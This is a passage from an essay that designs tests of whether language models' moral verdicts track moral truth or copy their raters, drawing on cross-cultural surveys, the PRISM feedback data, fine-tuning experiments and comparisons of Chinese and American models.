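A third instrument is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) describes and adapts it. A self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, and the respondent says which group it should save. Each group has one to five characters from a fixed cast that includes a pregnant woman, a doctor, an athlete, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

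Each dilemma varies one thing and holds the others constant. To measure the effect of age, a dilemma might set two girls against two elderly women. Other dilemmas vary gender, fitness, social status, species or the number of lives. The result on each dimension is a percentage, such as the share of choices that saved the younger group. People in 233 countries and territories gave roughly 40 million responses, and the analysis covers the 130 countries and territories that had at least 100 respondents.

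This design shows which feature of a case changes people's answers, which a one-word survey item cannot do, and the study is very large. But a percentage based on 100 respondents from a country could easily be off by 10 points in either direction, and people who choose to play an online game about car crashes are not a random sample of any population. The dilemmas also force a choice, so respondents who think social status should never count, and would rather toss a coin, cannot say so. Jin and colleagues warn that the answers contain culturally specific biases and do not prescribe what a system should do. The dilemmas about executives and homeless people are therefore interesting for the test, because a preference for the executive could plausibly be an error that many populations share.

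### Whether the same number means the same thing

An instrument is useful for comparing pools only if it has *measurement invariance*, meaning that its items measure the same thing in every population. Suppose a questionnaire tries to measure an underlying attitude $\eta$. A standard model of someone's answer $x$ to one item is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the answer that a person with an attitude of zero would give on average, $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Researchers fit the model in each country and check which parts are the same across countries. If the same items go with the same attitudes everywhere, the questionnaire has configural invariance. If $\lambda$ is also equal across countries, it has metric invariance, and researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as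 age. Comparing countries' averages also requires $\tau$ to be equal, which is called scalar invariance.

Suppose the average attitude is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1 in two countries, but people in the first tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, so $\tau$ is 1.5 there and 0.5 in the second. Their average answers, $\tau + 2\lambda$, are 3.5 and 2.5. A researcher who compared these answers would report a one-point moral difference between populations with the same average attitude.

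It would be rash to choose the populations using the first moral foundations questionnaire, because its scores may not be comparable across countries. Atari and colleagues cite a test of its 20-item version in 27 countries, which concluded that it lacked the invariance needed for meaningful comparisons. Atari's work on Iran and the United States also found that people used the items differently, so the raw scores were not comparable. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the opposite, using a short form in 30 WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. A stable set of five factors would not by itself make the averages comparable, but the findings still seem to conflict.

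Atari and colleagues tested the MFQ-2 in 19 populations with several methods, including one called alignment, which can estimate group averages even when some items work differently in different populations. They concluded that the MFQ-2 is reliable and valid across cultures. This is encouraging, but they were assessing a new instrument that they had developed themselves.

The value scales built from the World Values Survey also have problems. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a warning from Alemán and Woods (2016) that these scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The check requires several items, so it can't be run on a single item such as "divorce", which could have the same problem.

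Countries also conduct the survey in different ways. The World Values Survey dataset record lists face-to-face interviews as the main method, with exceptions that include Australia (online and by post) and the United States (online and by telephone) but not Jordan. People may be more reluctant to express tolerance of homosexuality to an interviewer than on a web form, so part of the gap between Jordan and Australia could come from the difference in survey method.

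Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For Jordanian opinion to be evenly split on whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, about two in five respondents would have to be hiding their view. The Nigerian average of 6.05 for beating children is only half a point above the middle of the scale, so a modest difference in how people use the numbers could put it on the other side. The test can still work with imperfect invariance if researchers choose questions on which the pools are far apart, because it depends only on which side of the scale each pool is on.

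### Countries and moral outlooks

Most cross-cultural data are sorted by country, but recruiting an Egyptian pool and a Cypriot pool is not enough, because people within each country also disagree. On beating children, the average answer was 3.87 in Egypt and 1.47 in Cyprus, which is a big difference. Yet if researchers mixed equal numbers of answers from the two countries, nationality would account for only about 31% of the variance. The rest would come from disagreement within each country. More than one in five Egyptians gave the answer that most Cypriots gave.

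Wightman and colleagues give the best recent measurement of how much country matters, although it is indirect. They asked ten language models the questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how closely each model's answers matched each respondent's, from 0 to 1, then tried to predict that score from the respondent's country, from 15 social traits such as education, income and religion, and from both together.

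Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as the 15 traits explained together. The average scores of Bulgaria and Sweden were further apart than those of any two groups defined by a single trait. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social make-up hardly reduced the gaps between countries. The paper's title is therefore right but slightly misleading, since country mattered a good deal. The best prediction from country and traits combined still left 57% of the variation unexplained.

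The result also depended on the questions. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 items about abstract personal values, in which respondents say how much a described person is like them. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to broader questions reflect a country's politics and media. Items on abortion or euthanasia seem closer to the broader questions, which makes nationality more useful for choosing pools than the research on abstract values suggests. But the scores measure how well a person matches a language model, and two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much moral outlooks differ between countries.

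A study of offensive language points more strongly to individuals. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to each rate 40 social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They treated the ratings as moral judgments about language. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the differences remained after controlling for age, gender and social status. Giving half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

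With so many ratings, though, very small differences can be statistically significant. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 to 1.19, with the highest in the Arab countries, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Participants also filled in the MFQ-2, and those who scored a point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 higher. The country's average care score had a larger estimated effect, 0.27, but with 21 countries the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

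Some of that 39.5% probably reflects differences in severity rather than outlook, because some people give high numbers to everything. Even so, recruiting by nationality alone would be inefficient. Researchers can instead ask people the questions first and group them by their answers, for example Egyptians who think that beating children is sometimes justifiable and Egyptians who think it never is, so that the pools are certain to disagree. They should still record country, because pools from separate countries are less likely to share a bias, and the best design may select people by both country and answers.

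### Existing feedback that could supply pools

Recruiting and paying raters is expensive, so it is worth checking whether existing data would be enough. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values. They then chose a topic, typed an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. Participants had to hold some conversations about their values and some about subjects that people in their community disagree on, so many conversations were about abortion, religion and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians.

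Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to the profile of the person who gave it, so a researcher can form pools of raters by religion, age or region after the fact. They gave raters no guidelines on what counts as a good reply, so shared instructions can't be the reason that two pools agree.

Which model comes out best depends on who takes part. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places when they counted only American participants. The smallest Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral's 7B model rose seven among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people were enough to change the order of the top ten.

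A second experiment let different groups choose a model and measured how satisfied everyone else would be with it. Groups of 10 or 20 people more often chose poorly for the population than larger groups did. When only men chose, American women and non-binary people fared worse. One hundred white Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative hundred did, but their choices left non-white Americans worse off. The most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time, even though they chose between at most four models at a time.

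These results show that changing the raters changes the feedback a developer would train on, but not how much of that change comes from different moral views. Length, formatting and refusals also affected the scores. The measured features of style explained only 6% of the variation, but a participant in Asia may simply have disliked how a small Llama model wrote. The participants picked their own topics, so two pools will seldom have rated replies to the same question. They could also rate only what the 21 models wrote, so if every model declined to defend beating children, a participant who approved of it could not reward that view.

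PRISM is also limited by its size. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples of at least 300 people each in Britain and the United States, which leaves at most 900 for the other 73 countries, or about 12 per country. Outside Britain and the United States, PRISM can supply regional pools at best. Its participants were English-speaking workers on one recruitment website, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues collected the data in late 2023 with models that are now long out of date, although what participants said about their values is less dated.

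The offensiveness data, by contrast, cover many items with few ratings each. Different regions rated the same 4,554 comments, but each comment has only about four usable ratings per region. That is enough to train a classifier of regional taste on the whole set, but far too few to estimate what a region thinks of any one comment. The participants were again fluent readers of English, so an Egyptian pool drawn from either dataset would be less representative of Egypt than the survey's 1,200 interviewees. The researchers may learn more about their raters by asking them the survey questions directly.

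### Sorting the questions

Once the pools are recruited, each candidate question needs a fixed yes-or-no wording. Before any training, the raters should answer each question in the same wording the models will get. National survey results are a poor substitute because they describe people outside the pool and may be years old. The World Values Survey, for example, finished its seventh wave in 2021 and, according to IHSN, planned the next for 2024 to 2026.

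A pool's view is clear if its majority is unlikely to be due to chance. By the usual 95% standard, that means at least 56% of 300 raters, 60% of 100, or 10 of 12. A question can then go into one of three groups.

| Group | How the pools answer | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed questions | Clear majorities on the same side in every pool | No particular reason to suspect the majorities |
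| Dividing questions | Clear majorities on opposite sides | A disagreement that remains when everyone has the same facts |
| Suspect questions | Clear majorities on the same side in every pool | An independent reason to think that all the pools may be wrong |

Questions on which some pool has no clear view are best left out, because a model's answer to them would reveal little either way.

*Agreed questions*, which probably include whether stealing property is wrong, are the least informative about moral truth, because we would expect the same answer from a model that tracks moral truth and a model that predicts its raters' views. They are still useful for checking the experiment. If a model trained on raters who overwhelmingly condemn theft answers that theft is fine, something has gone wrong in the training or the prompt, and its other answers deserve little trust. Agreed questions can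 also show how consistent a model is when its feedback doesn't conflict, which gives a baseline for judging harder questions.

Questions that divide the populations provide most of the evidence, because models that merely copy their raters will split as the raters do. The clearest case in the table is homosexuality, with rater pools resembling the Jordanian and Australian samples. If the models agreed there, the main remaining explanations would be that they track moral truth or that their judgments have a common source.

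The size of the majorities matters too. In the earlier example, raters who leaned the other way by only 3 to 2 lowered a pretrained model's odds from 20 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so its disagreement with them would be almost uninformative. Raters who lean the other way by 9 to 1, as the Jordanian sample did, would lower the same model's odds to about 2 to 1.

Researchers can reduce factual disagreement by writing the facts into the question, for example that the beating leaves no injury, or that the child is nine and has stolen money. But if a case is very specific, everyone may agree about it. Some beliefs, such as those about pollution from death, are also too closely tied to the moral view for a sentence in the prompt to remove them. Questions that depend on such beliefs are better left out.

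*Suspect questions* look exactly like agreed questions in the data, so identifying them requires outside information, most obviously about interests that every pool shares. For example, all the raters are human, and nearly all live in societies that eat animals. They are also all alive now, so no pool represents people who will live in two hundred years. A preference for saving an executive over a homeless person would also be suspect if it appeared in every country, because raters everywhere may have learned to associate status with worth.

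If the models agree with the raters on a suspect question, where all the raters may share a bias, the result doesn't show whether the models track moral truth. The result is informative when models from every pool reject what all their raters believe. Copying the raters can't explain that, though a dissenting view in the pretraining text could. Researchers decide which questions are suspect, but they are human and may share the bias, so their list will tend to miss errors that nobody has noticed yet.

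## Training one model for each population

Researchers need models that differ only in who rated their replies. The simplest way to get them is to copy one pretrained model several times and fine-tune (further train) each copy with feedback from raters in a single population. The copies start out identical, so any difference between the finished models comes from either the feedback or chance.

### The procedure

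A full version has five steps.

1. Write moral prompts with several replies to each, and ask every pool to judge the same replies.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the shared pretrained model, known as the base model, on each pool's judgments. Use the same number of judgments, training method and settings for every copy.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning on each pool several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the training program's random choices.
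4. Check that each model has learned its pool's opinions.
5. Put questions that played no part in the training to all the models, in the same words, and compare their verdicts.

Raters can reward only what they see, so the replies have to cover both sides of a question. Incomplete coverage weakens the PRISM conversations. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating replies with an uncensored model. They told it, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or to focus on equality, so their raters saw a wide range of views.

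For the fine-tuning itself, developers can skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model straight from pairs of replies. In the ideal case described earlier, the finished model's probability of a reply, $p(y)$, is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Turning this around gives the difference in reward between two replies:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)} - \ln\frac{p(B)}{p_0(B)}\right]$$

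DPO puts the right-hand side into the formula for the probability that raters prefer A to B, then changes the model until that probability fits the raters' choices. In the ideal case this produces the same finished model as training with a reward model would, so every copy still inherits the base model's leanings.

Retraining with new seeds shows how much of the difference between models is due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports sizable differences between training runs that varied only in the seed, especially on small datasets, and a pool's feedback is usually a small dataset. That work predates today's large models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) retrained models with 7 and 11 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) using three seeds each. The models' cognitive biases (systematic errors in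 reasoning) varied slightly more from seed to seed than their factual knowledge did.

Suppose models trained on one pool answer "not justifiable" 70% of the time on average, models trained on another pool do so 60% of the time, and retraining on the same pool shifts the figure by a standard deviation of 8 points. With three models per pool, the standard error of the gap is 8 × √(2/3), or about 6.5 points, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. With ten models per pool, the standard error is 3.6 points and the gap is probably real. Noise is a bigger danger in this test than in most because researchers are hoping to find agreement, and a study with few models per pool will often miss real differences. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how close two models must be to count as agreeing.

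The final step uses new questions because strong enough feedback can teach a model to give almost any answer to a question that the feedback covers. If Nigerian raters rewarded "justifiable" on a test question during training and the model still answered "not justifiable", the most likely explanation would be that the training was too weak. On a new question, a model that has learned its raters' views should extend their outlook, whereas a model that tracks moral truth might go against it. Researchers already know what each pool thinks about all the dividing questions, so they can split them at random, train on two-thirds and test on the rest.

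### Models that learned from different groups of raters

Ali and colleagues come closest to carrying out this procedure with real people. They recruited 1,095 raters through Prolific, 563 of them in the United States and 525 in Germany (the rest did not say where they lived). Each rated five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias. That gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

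Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. The raters came from Germany and the United States, but the study did not compare models trained on each country's raters. They did this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies for toxicity and emotional awareness.

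Men rated the same replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. The table shows how much the choice of raters affected the models, then how much some technical choices did. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, and a negative figure means less toxicity.

| Change in training | Quality scored | Difference |
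|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' feedback instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point rating scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's rating | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Every rating instead of unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | −0.203 |

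The three group differences were small but statistically significant, and they were consistent across the seven base models. The handling of disagreement among raters mattered more than the raters' identity, and the number of points on the scale mattered about as much. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, so using only unanimous ratings would have left very little to train on, which may partly explain why the handling of disagreement mattered more. A researcher who trained one pool's model on majority votes and another's on all the ratings could produce a larger difference than any found between the groups.

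A group's ratings did not always predict how the model trained on its feedback would score. Conservatives and Black raters gave the replies higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower for it. This may be because raters who give high marks to most replies provide less information about which replies are better. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White raters. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which is good enough to rank replies, but its scores could still be biased by a few points.

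The raters also disagreed within their own groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Conservatives hardly shared a view of any given reply, so a model had little chance of learning one. This is another reason to choose raters by their answers to the moral questions.

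Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24, seven times the gap between the women's model and the men's. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on ratings of emotional awareness. Much of the effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to be general and would have occurred with either group of raters. This is more troubling for the moral test than the previous finding, because a similar effect would push every copy towards the same verdict. Researchers could measure it by fine-tuning an extra copy on feedback unrelated to morality, such as ratings of how clearly replies explain a recipe.

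The group differences, however, did not generalize. The model trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from the one trained on men's. If training on moral opinions generalizes as little, feedback on theft or bribery won't teach a model its raters' views on divorce, and its answers to questions kept out of training will mostly reflect the base model.

Toxicity and emotional awareness are also not moral verdicts, since a reply can politely defend something terrible or rudely condemn it. The raters came from two rich Western countries, and all the prompts were about gender. Ali and colleagues have shown that small groups can shape a model's manner, but their experiment wasn't designed to test whether groups of raters with opposite moral views would give it opposite verdicts.

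### Whether fine-tuning transmits a pool's opinions

Researchers have tried to train models to answer like people from particular countries, with mixed results. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, to answer like Germans and, separately, like Mexicans. They trained the models on a selection of World Values Survey questions, paraphrases of those questions, and target answers based on each country's responses. They then tested the models on four topics that were not in the training data: happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

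Their fidelity score compares a model's answers with those of survey respondents in hundreds of groups defined by traits such as country, age and education. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1. *Accuracy* measures how close the model comes to each group's answers, *adaptability* measures whether its answers differ between groups as much as they do in the survey, and *structure* measures whether groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model's answers. The score is the cube root of their product, so a low value on any one of them lowers the whole score. Across all models and conditions, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Even with perfect adaptability, those two figures would give a score of 0.37.

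German fine-tuning raised the score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Mexican fine-tuning raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23. The average changes were small but in the wrong direction, at −0.024 for German and −0.014 for Mexican fine-tuning. Mexican fine-tuning moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, but German fine-tuning moved them further from the German average. Adaptability also fell for both countries, so the models became worse at representing differences between groups within each country.

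This shows that a researcher can train a "German" model with a published method and get one that answers less like Germans on new questions. The fourth step of the procedure would detect this. The result doesn't show that models can't learn a country's moral opinions, because Da Silva and colleagues used survey answers in English, not raters' preferences, and their four test questions are more about happiness and habits than ethics.

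Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a possible reason why models trained on a population mispredict its answers to new questions. They tested versions of a model that were each fine-tuned on one group's Reddit posts, such as those of people answering questions in the forum AskAGerman. These versions came closer to the group's answers on single survey questions than a model that was only told to answer as a member of the group. But they were slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither method came close to the human pattern. To predict a population's answer to an unfamiliar question, a model needs to know which of the population's other opinions are relevant, so it could match every trained question and still misjudge the rest.

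#### Reward models for single countries

The PRISM conversations allow a more direct experiment because they include people's ratings of replies. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to train a reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The paper starts from a general reward model trained on broad preference data and tests how often each version ranks two replies in the same order as the country's raters. Guessing would score 50%. Across the countries, the general model averaged 58.6%, the versions fine-tuned on a country's ratings averaged 62.1%, and the best variant of the paper's proposed method averaged 63.4%.

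These gains are modest, and the general model already agreed with most of the ratings. Oh and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the country's model agreed with its raters on only 27% of these pairs and still ranked the rest as the general model did. If the same is true of moral judgments, the trained models would fail to reproduce most of the contrary opinions that the test relies on.

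More selective training can help models capture their raters' dissent, but it can also lower overall accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained only on pairs where the raters disagreed with the general model, the resulting models agreed with their raters on 63% of such pairs. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, which is worse than guessing, because the models had also unlearned the preferences that the raters shared with everyone else.

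The proposed method tries to balance these effects by giving a judgment less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees with it. If the general model scores the raters' preferred reply 2 points below the other one, the judgment's weight is $e^{-2/\beta}$, or about 0.14 when $\beta = 1$. This is reasonable for a company that wants a Chilean product without extreme views. It would be a mistake in a test of moral truth, because it reduces the influence of the opinions on which the pools differ most and so pushes the models toward agreement.

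#### Side effects and the choice of base model

A small amount of training data from one pool can change a model's answers, including its verdicts on questions, or about people, that the pool never considered. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five demographic profiles whose survey answers it matched worst. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced the model's mismatch by 16.8% and improved the match for all five profiles. The worst-matched profiles had been American, but after the training they were all elderly Chinese people.

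The same data can also have different effects on different base models. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 people about Sri Lankan values, kept the 40 that a majority endorsed, and turned Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 training examples based on them. Fine-tuning on these examples improved two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a test of value judgments in English and Sinhala, but gave uneven results on Aya, a multilingual model from another developer. Testing only one of these model families would have given a misleading picture of the data's effects.

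Muthugala and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini choose which value each news story illustrated and write the scenarios and explanations for their examples. If researchers used one model to write up every pool's opinions this way, all the copies would learn its phrasing and perhaps some of its attitudes.

### Learning from what people do

Raters may not act on the answers they give, so some researchers infer values from behaviour. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to make and deliver as many onion soups as possible, next to another chef who had further to walk for onions. The player could put an onion on a shared counter for the other chef, but this took time and so lowered the player's own score. The players did not know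 that the other chef was a program. In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players gave away 0.14.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. It assigns a reward to each feature of the game, such as "there are onions in my pot" or "the other player has an onion", and adjusts the rewards until the observed choices look like sensible ways of earning them. Both groups' agents put a high value on onions in the pot, but the agent that learned from Latino players put a higher value on the other player having an onion than the other group's agent did.

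The difference carried over to new situations. Oliveira and colleagues tested the agents in six rearranged kitchens without further training, and the Latino agent was more generous in all six. It also donated more often in a different problem, where each agent could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. This second result depended on the researchers specifying by hand that onions in the game corresponded to money in the new problem.

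The experiment is useful for the moral test mainly because the agents had no pretraining text in common. They differed as their groups did, which suggests that a pool's values can show clearly without a large shared background to obscure them. But the agents could only learn to be more or less generous, because the researchers had chosen the features that the rewards could depend on. An agent that learned from a selfish group would also be selfish, just as a model of its raters repeats their mistakes.

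The average difference between the groups was also smaller than the variation within either group. Players who received help in the second round were much more generous in the third, so a minute with a helpful partner could change the behaviour from which the researchers inferred a group's values.

In a check worth copying, Oliveira and colleagues trained two more agents alongside the Latino and White ones, one on behaviour in which the player shared every onion and one on behaviour in which the player shared none. These two agents were the most and least generous, which showed that the method could detect a difference if there was one.

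### Why similar models are weak evidence

Suppose researchers fine-tune four copies of a base model on data from four populations that disagree about whether beating children is justifiable, and all four models answer "not justifiable". Before treating this agreement as evidence of moral truth, the researchers need to check whether the fine-tuning passed on each population's opinions.

In the earlier worked example, models that repeat the views of independent societies agree on a dividing question only 2% of the time, while models that track moral truth agree 80% of the time. Agreement therefore favours tracking over copying by 40 to 1. But if there is one chance in four that the training didn't work, and in that case the copies agree 80% of the time because they all answer as the base model does, the probability of agreement without tracking rises to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 21.5%. Agreement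 then favours tracking by less than 4 to 1, about a tenth of the original ratio.

Checking the models on the trained questions reduces this doubt, and an artificial pool like those of Oliveira and colleagues reduces it further. Researchers could write a set of judgments that always favour "justifiable" and fine-tune a copy on them. If this copy still answers "not justifiable", the training is too weak to pass on any view, and the other copies' agreement is uninformative. They could also increase the amount of feedback in stages and record when each verdict flips. If a verdict takes the same amount of feedback to flip with the artificial pool as with a real one, it probably depends on how strongly the base model favours it.

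Models that pass these checks may still agree because of a common source. Their feedback may have little bearing on a new question, and their answers may then reflect the leanings of the base model they share. Researchers therefore have to vary the base model too.

### Crossing base models with rater pools

The stronger design uses at least two base models pretrained on separate text and fine-tunes each on the judgments of every rater pool. With two base models and two pools, comparing the four combinations shows whether a verdict changes with the pretraining text, the raters or neither.

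Itzhak and colleagues used a design of this kind, which they called cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases. They took two base models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They chose these two because their usual fine-tuned versions had opposite biases, which is the same reasoning as choosing questions that divide the pools. On one measure of the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1.

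They then measured 32 biases in every model. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other people had fine-tuned on the same two datasets.

If moral verdicts behave like cognitive biases, copies of one base model will tend to agree no matter who rates them. They may not behave that way, because the instruction datasets were not chosen to express opposing opinions, and raters who disagree strongly might have more influence. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so differences attributed to pretraining may not come from the training text alone.

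An example shows what crossing would add to the moral test. Suppose that base model A gives odds of 20 to 1 for "not justifiable", and base model B gives odds of 2 to 1 for "justifiable". One pool prefers "not justifiable" by 4 to 1, and the other prefers "justifiable" by 9 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the finished model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the pool's odds.

| | Raters lean "not justifiable", 4 to 1 | Raters lean "justifiable", 9 to 1 |
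|---|---|---|
| Base model A, 20 to 1 "not justifiable" | 80 to 1 "not justifiable" | 2.2 to 1 "not justifiable" |
| Base model B, 2 to 1 "justifiable" | 2 to 1 "not justifiable" | 18 to 1 "justifiable" |

A researcher who used only base model A would find that models trained on two opposed pools give the same verdict, and might report that the verdict doesn't depend on the pool. Repeating the training with base model B shows that the agreement came from A's pretraining.

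The bottom-right combination is the most informative, because the text and the raters both lean towards "justifiable". If those copies consistently answered "not justifiable", neither source could easily explain it. To rule out a side effect of fine-tuning, the copy trained on non-moral feedback would also have to lean towards "justifiable". Without a combination like this, four matching verdicts could mean that at least one strong influence favoured that verdict in every combination. Researchers should therefore measure each base model's leaning before fine-tuning, and look for questions that divide both the base models and the rater pools.

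Fine-tuning would take much less computing than pretraining. Two base models, four pools and five seeds make 40 training runs. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed 15 minutes per run, so 40 runs would take ten hours on one graphics processor, although reliable transmission might require far more data than they used. Ideally, the two base models would have the same design and size and differ only in their pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different bodies of text but rejected the idea as costly and unrealistic. Smaller models would cost less to pretrain, but they may not understand moral questions well enough for their verdicts to matter.

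## Using existing models from different countries, or prompts in different languages

Training a model for every population takes raters, money and a base model that the researcher is free to modify. At lower cost, a researcher can instead question models that companies in different countries have already released, or take one finished model and change the language of the prompt or the nationality that the prompt assigns to the model.

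Comparing existing models from different countries changes several things at once. A Chinese company and an American one may use different raters, give them different instructions, pretrain on a different mix of languages and work under different laws. Companies seldom say who rated their models' replies, so a model's country of origin allows only a guess about its raters. Prompting a model in another language leaves its parameters unchanged, so it doesn't vary the raters or any of these other factors.

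| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on each pool's feedback | The raters | Pretraining text, training method and settings |
| Compare companies' models | Raters, guidelines, text and law, all together | Nobody outside the companies knows, but probably a lot of internet text |
| Translate the prompt | The language of the question | The trained model |
| Assign a nationality | The question, which becomes one about other people's opinions | The trained model |

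### Ten Chinese and ten American models

The best comparison of models by country is *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had some reason to expect a difference, since the Chinese government requires models developed in China to embed socialist values. They chose ten models from each country, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama from the US and DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Ernie from China. They asked each model 20 times to answer the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey's 19 items on justifiability, then averaged its answers. For comparison, they had MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and survey answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

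To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average rating from all of their ratings and divided by the spread, so that people who rate everything highly wouldn't look unusual. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of adjusted ratings, which equals their correlation. It is 1 if the two respondents rank the items in the same order with the same relative gaps, and 0 if their answers are unrelated. The researchers compared Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans with the answers in English.

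All 20 models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the survey items, their similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30 on average. This gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese models, so the developer's country changed it by only 0.03. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.175, and the developer's country had no detectable effect on it.

Haslett and colleagues then removed items to see which ones produced the gap. On the MFQ-2, only removing the care items made the models noticeably less American, closing about a third of the gap. The models and the Americans rated care higher than any other concern, whereas the Chinese participants gave it average ratings. On the survey, four items contributed most to the gap.

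- Homosexuality and casual sex, which Chinese respondents found less justifiable than the Americans and the models did.
- Parents beating children and claiming benefits without being entitled to them, which Chinese respondents found more justifiable.

Abortion and divorce had smaller effects in the same direction as homosexuality. Removing any one item closed at most a tenth of the survey gap, so no single question explains the gap. The developer's country made a significant difference only on homosexuality, where the Chinese models were slightly more permissive than the American ones.

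The models from the two countries agree on questions that divide those countries, which could suggest that they track moral truth, but their shared answers are close to American opinion. If Americans happen to be right about homosexuality and about beating children, models that track moral truth would give these answers, but so would models that had absorbed American opinion from their training. The comparison is evidence against the idea that each model repeats the views of its developer's country, but few people who know how developers train models would have thought that likely.

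Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that the models' verdicts have a common source, 10% likely that they track moral truth, and 10% likely that they copy the local population. In the earlier worked example, the probability of agreement on a dividing question was 0.8 under tracking or a common source and 0.02 under copying. With those figures, agreement raises the probability of tracking from 10% to only 11%.

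#### Limits of the comparison

The MFQ-2 result is the weaker of the two. The Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. One possible reason is that the Americans' answers followed a clearer common pattern, which would make almost any sensible set of answers fit them better. But Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did, so some of the effect remains. On the survey items, the Chinese average was closer to the Chinese respondents, as expected.

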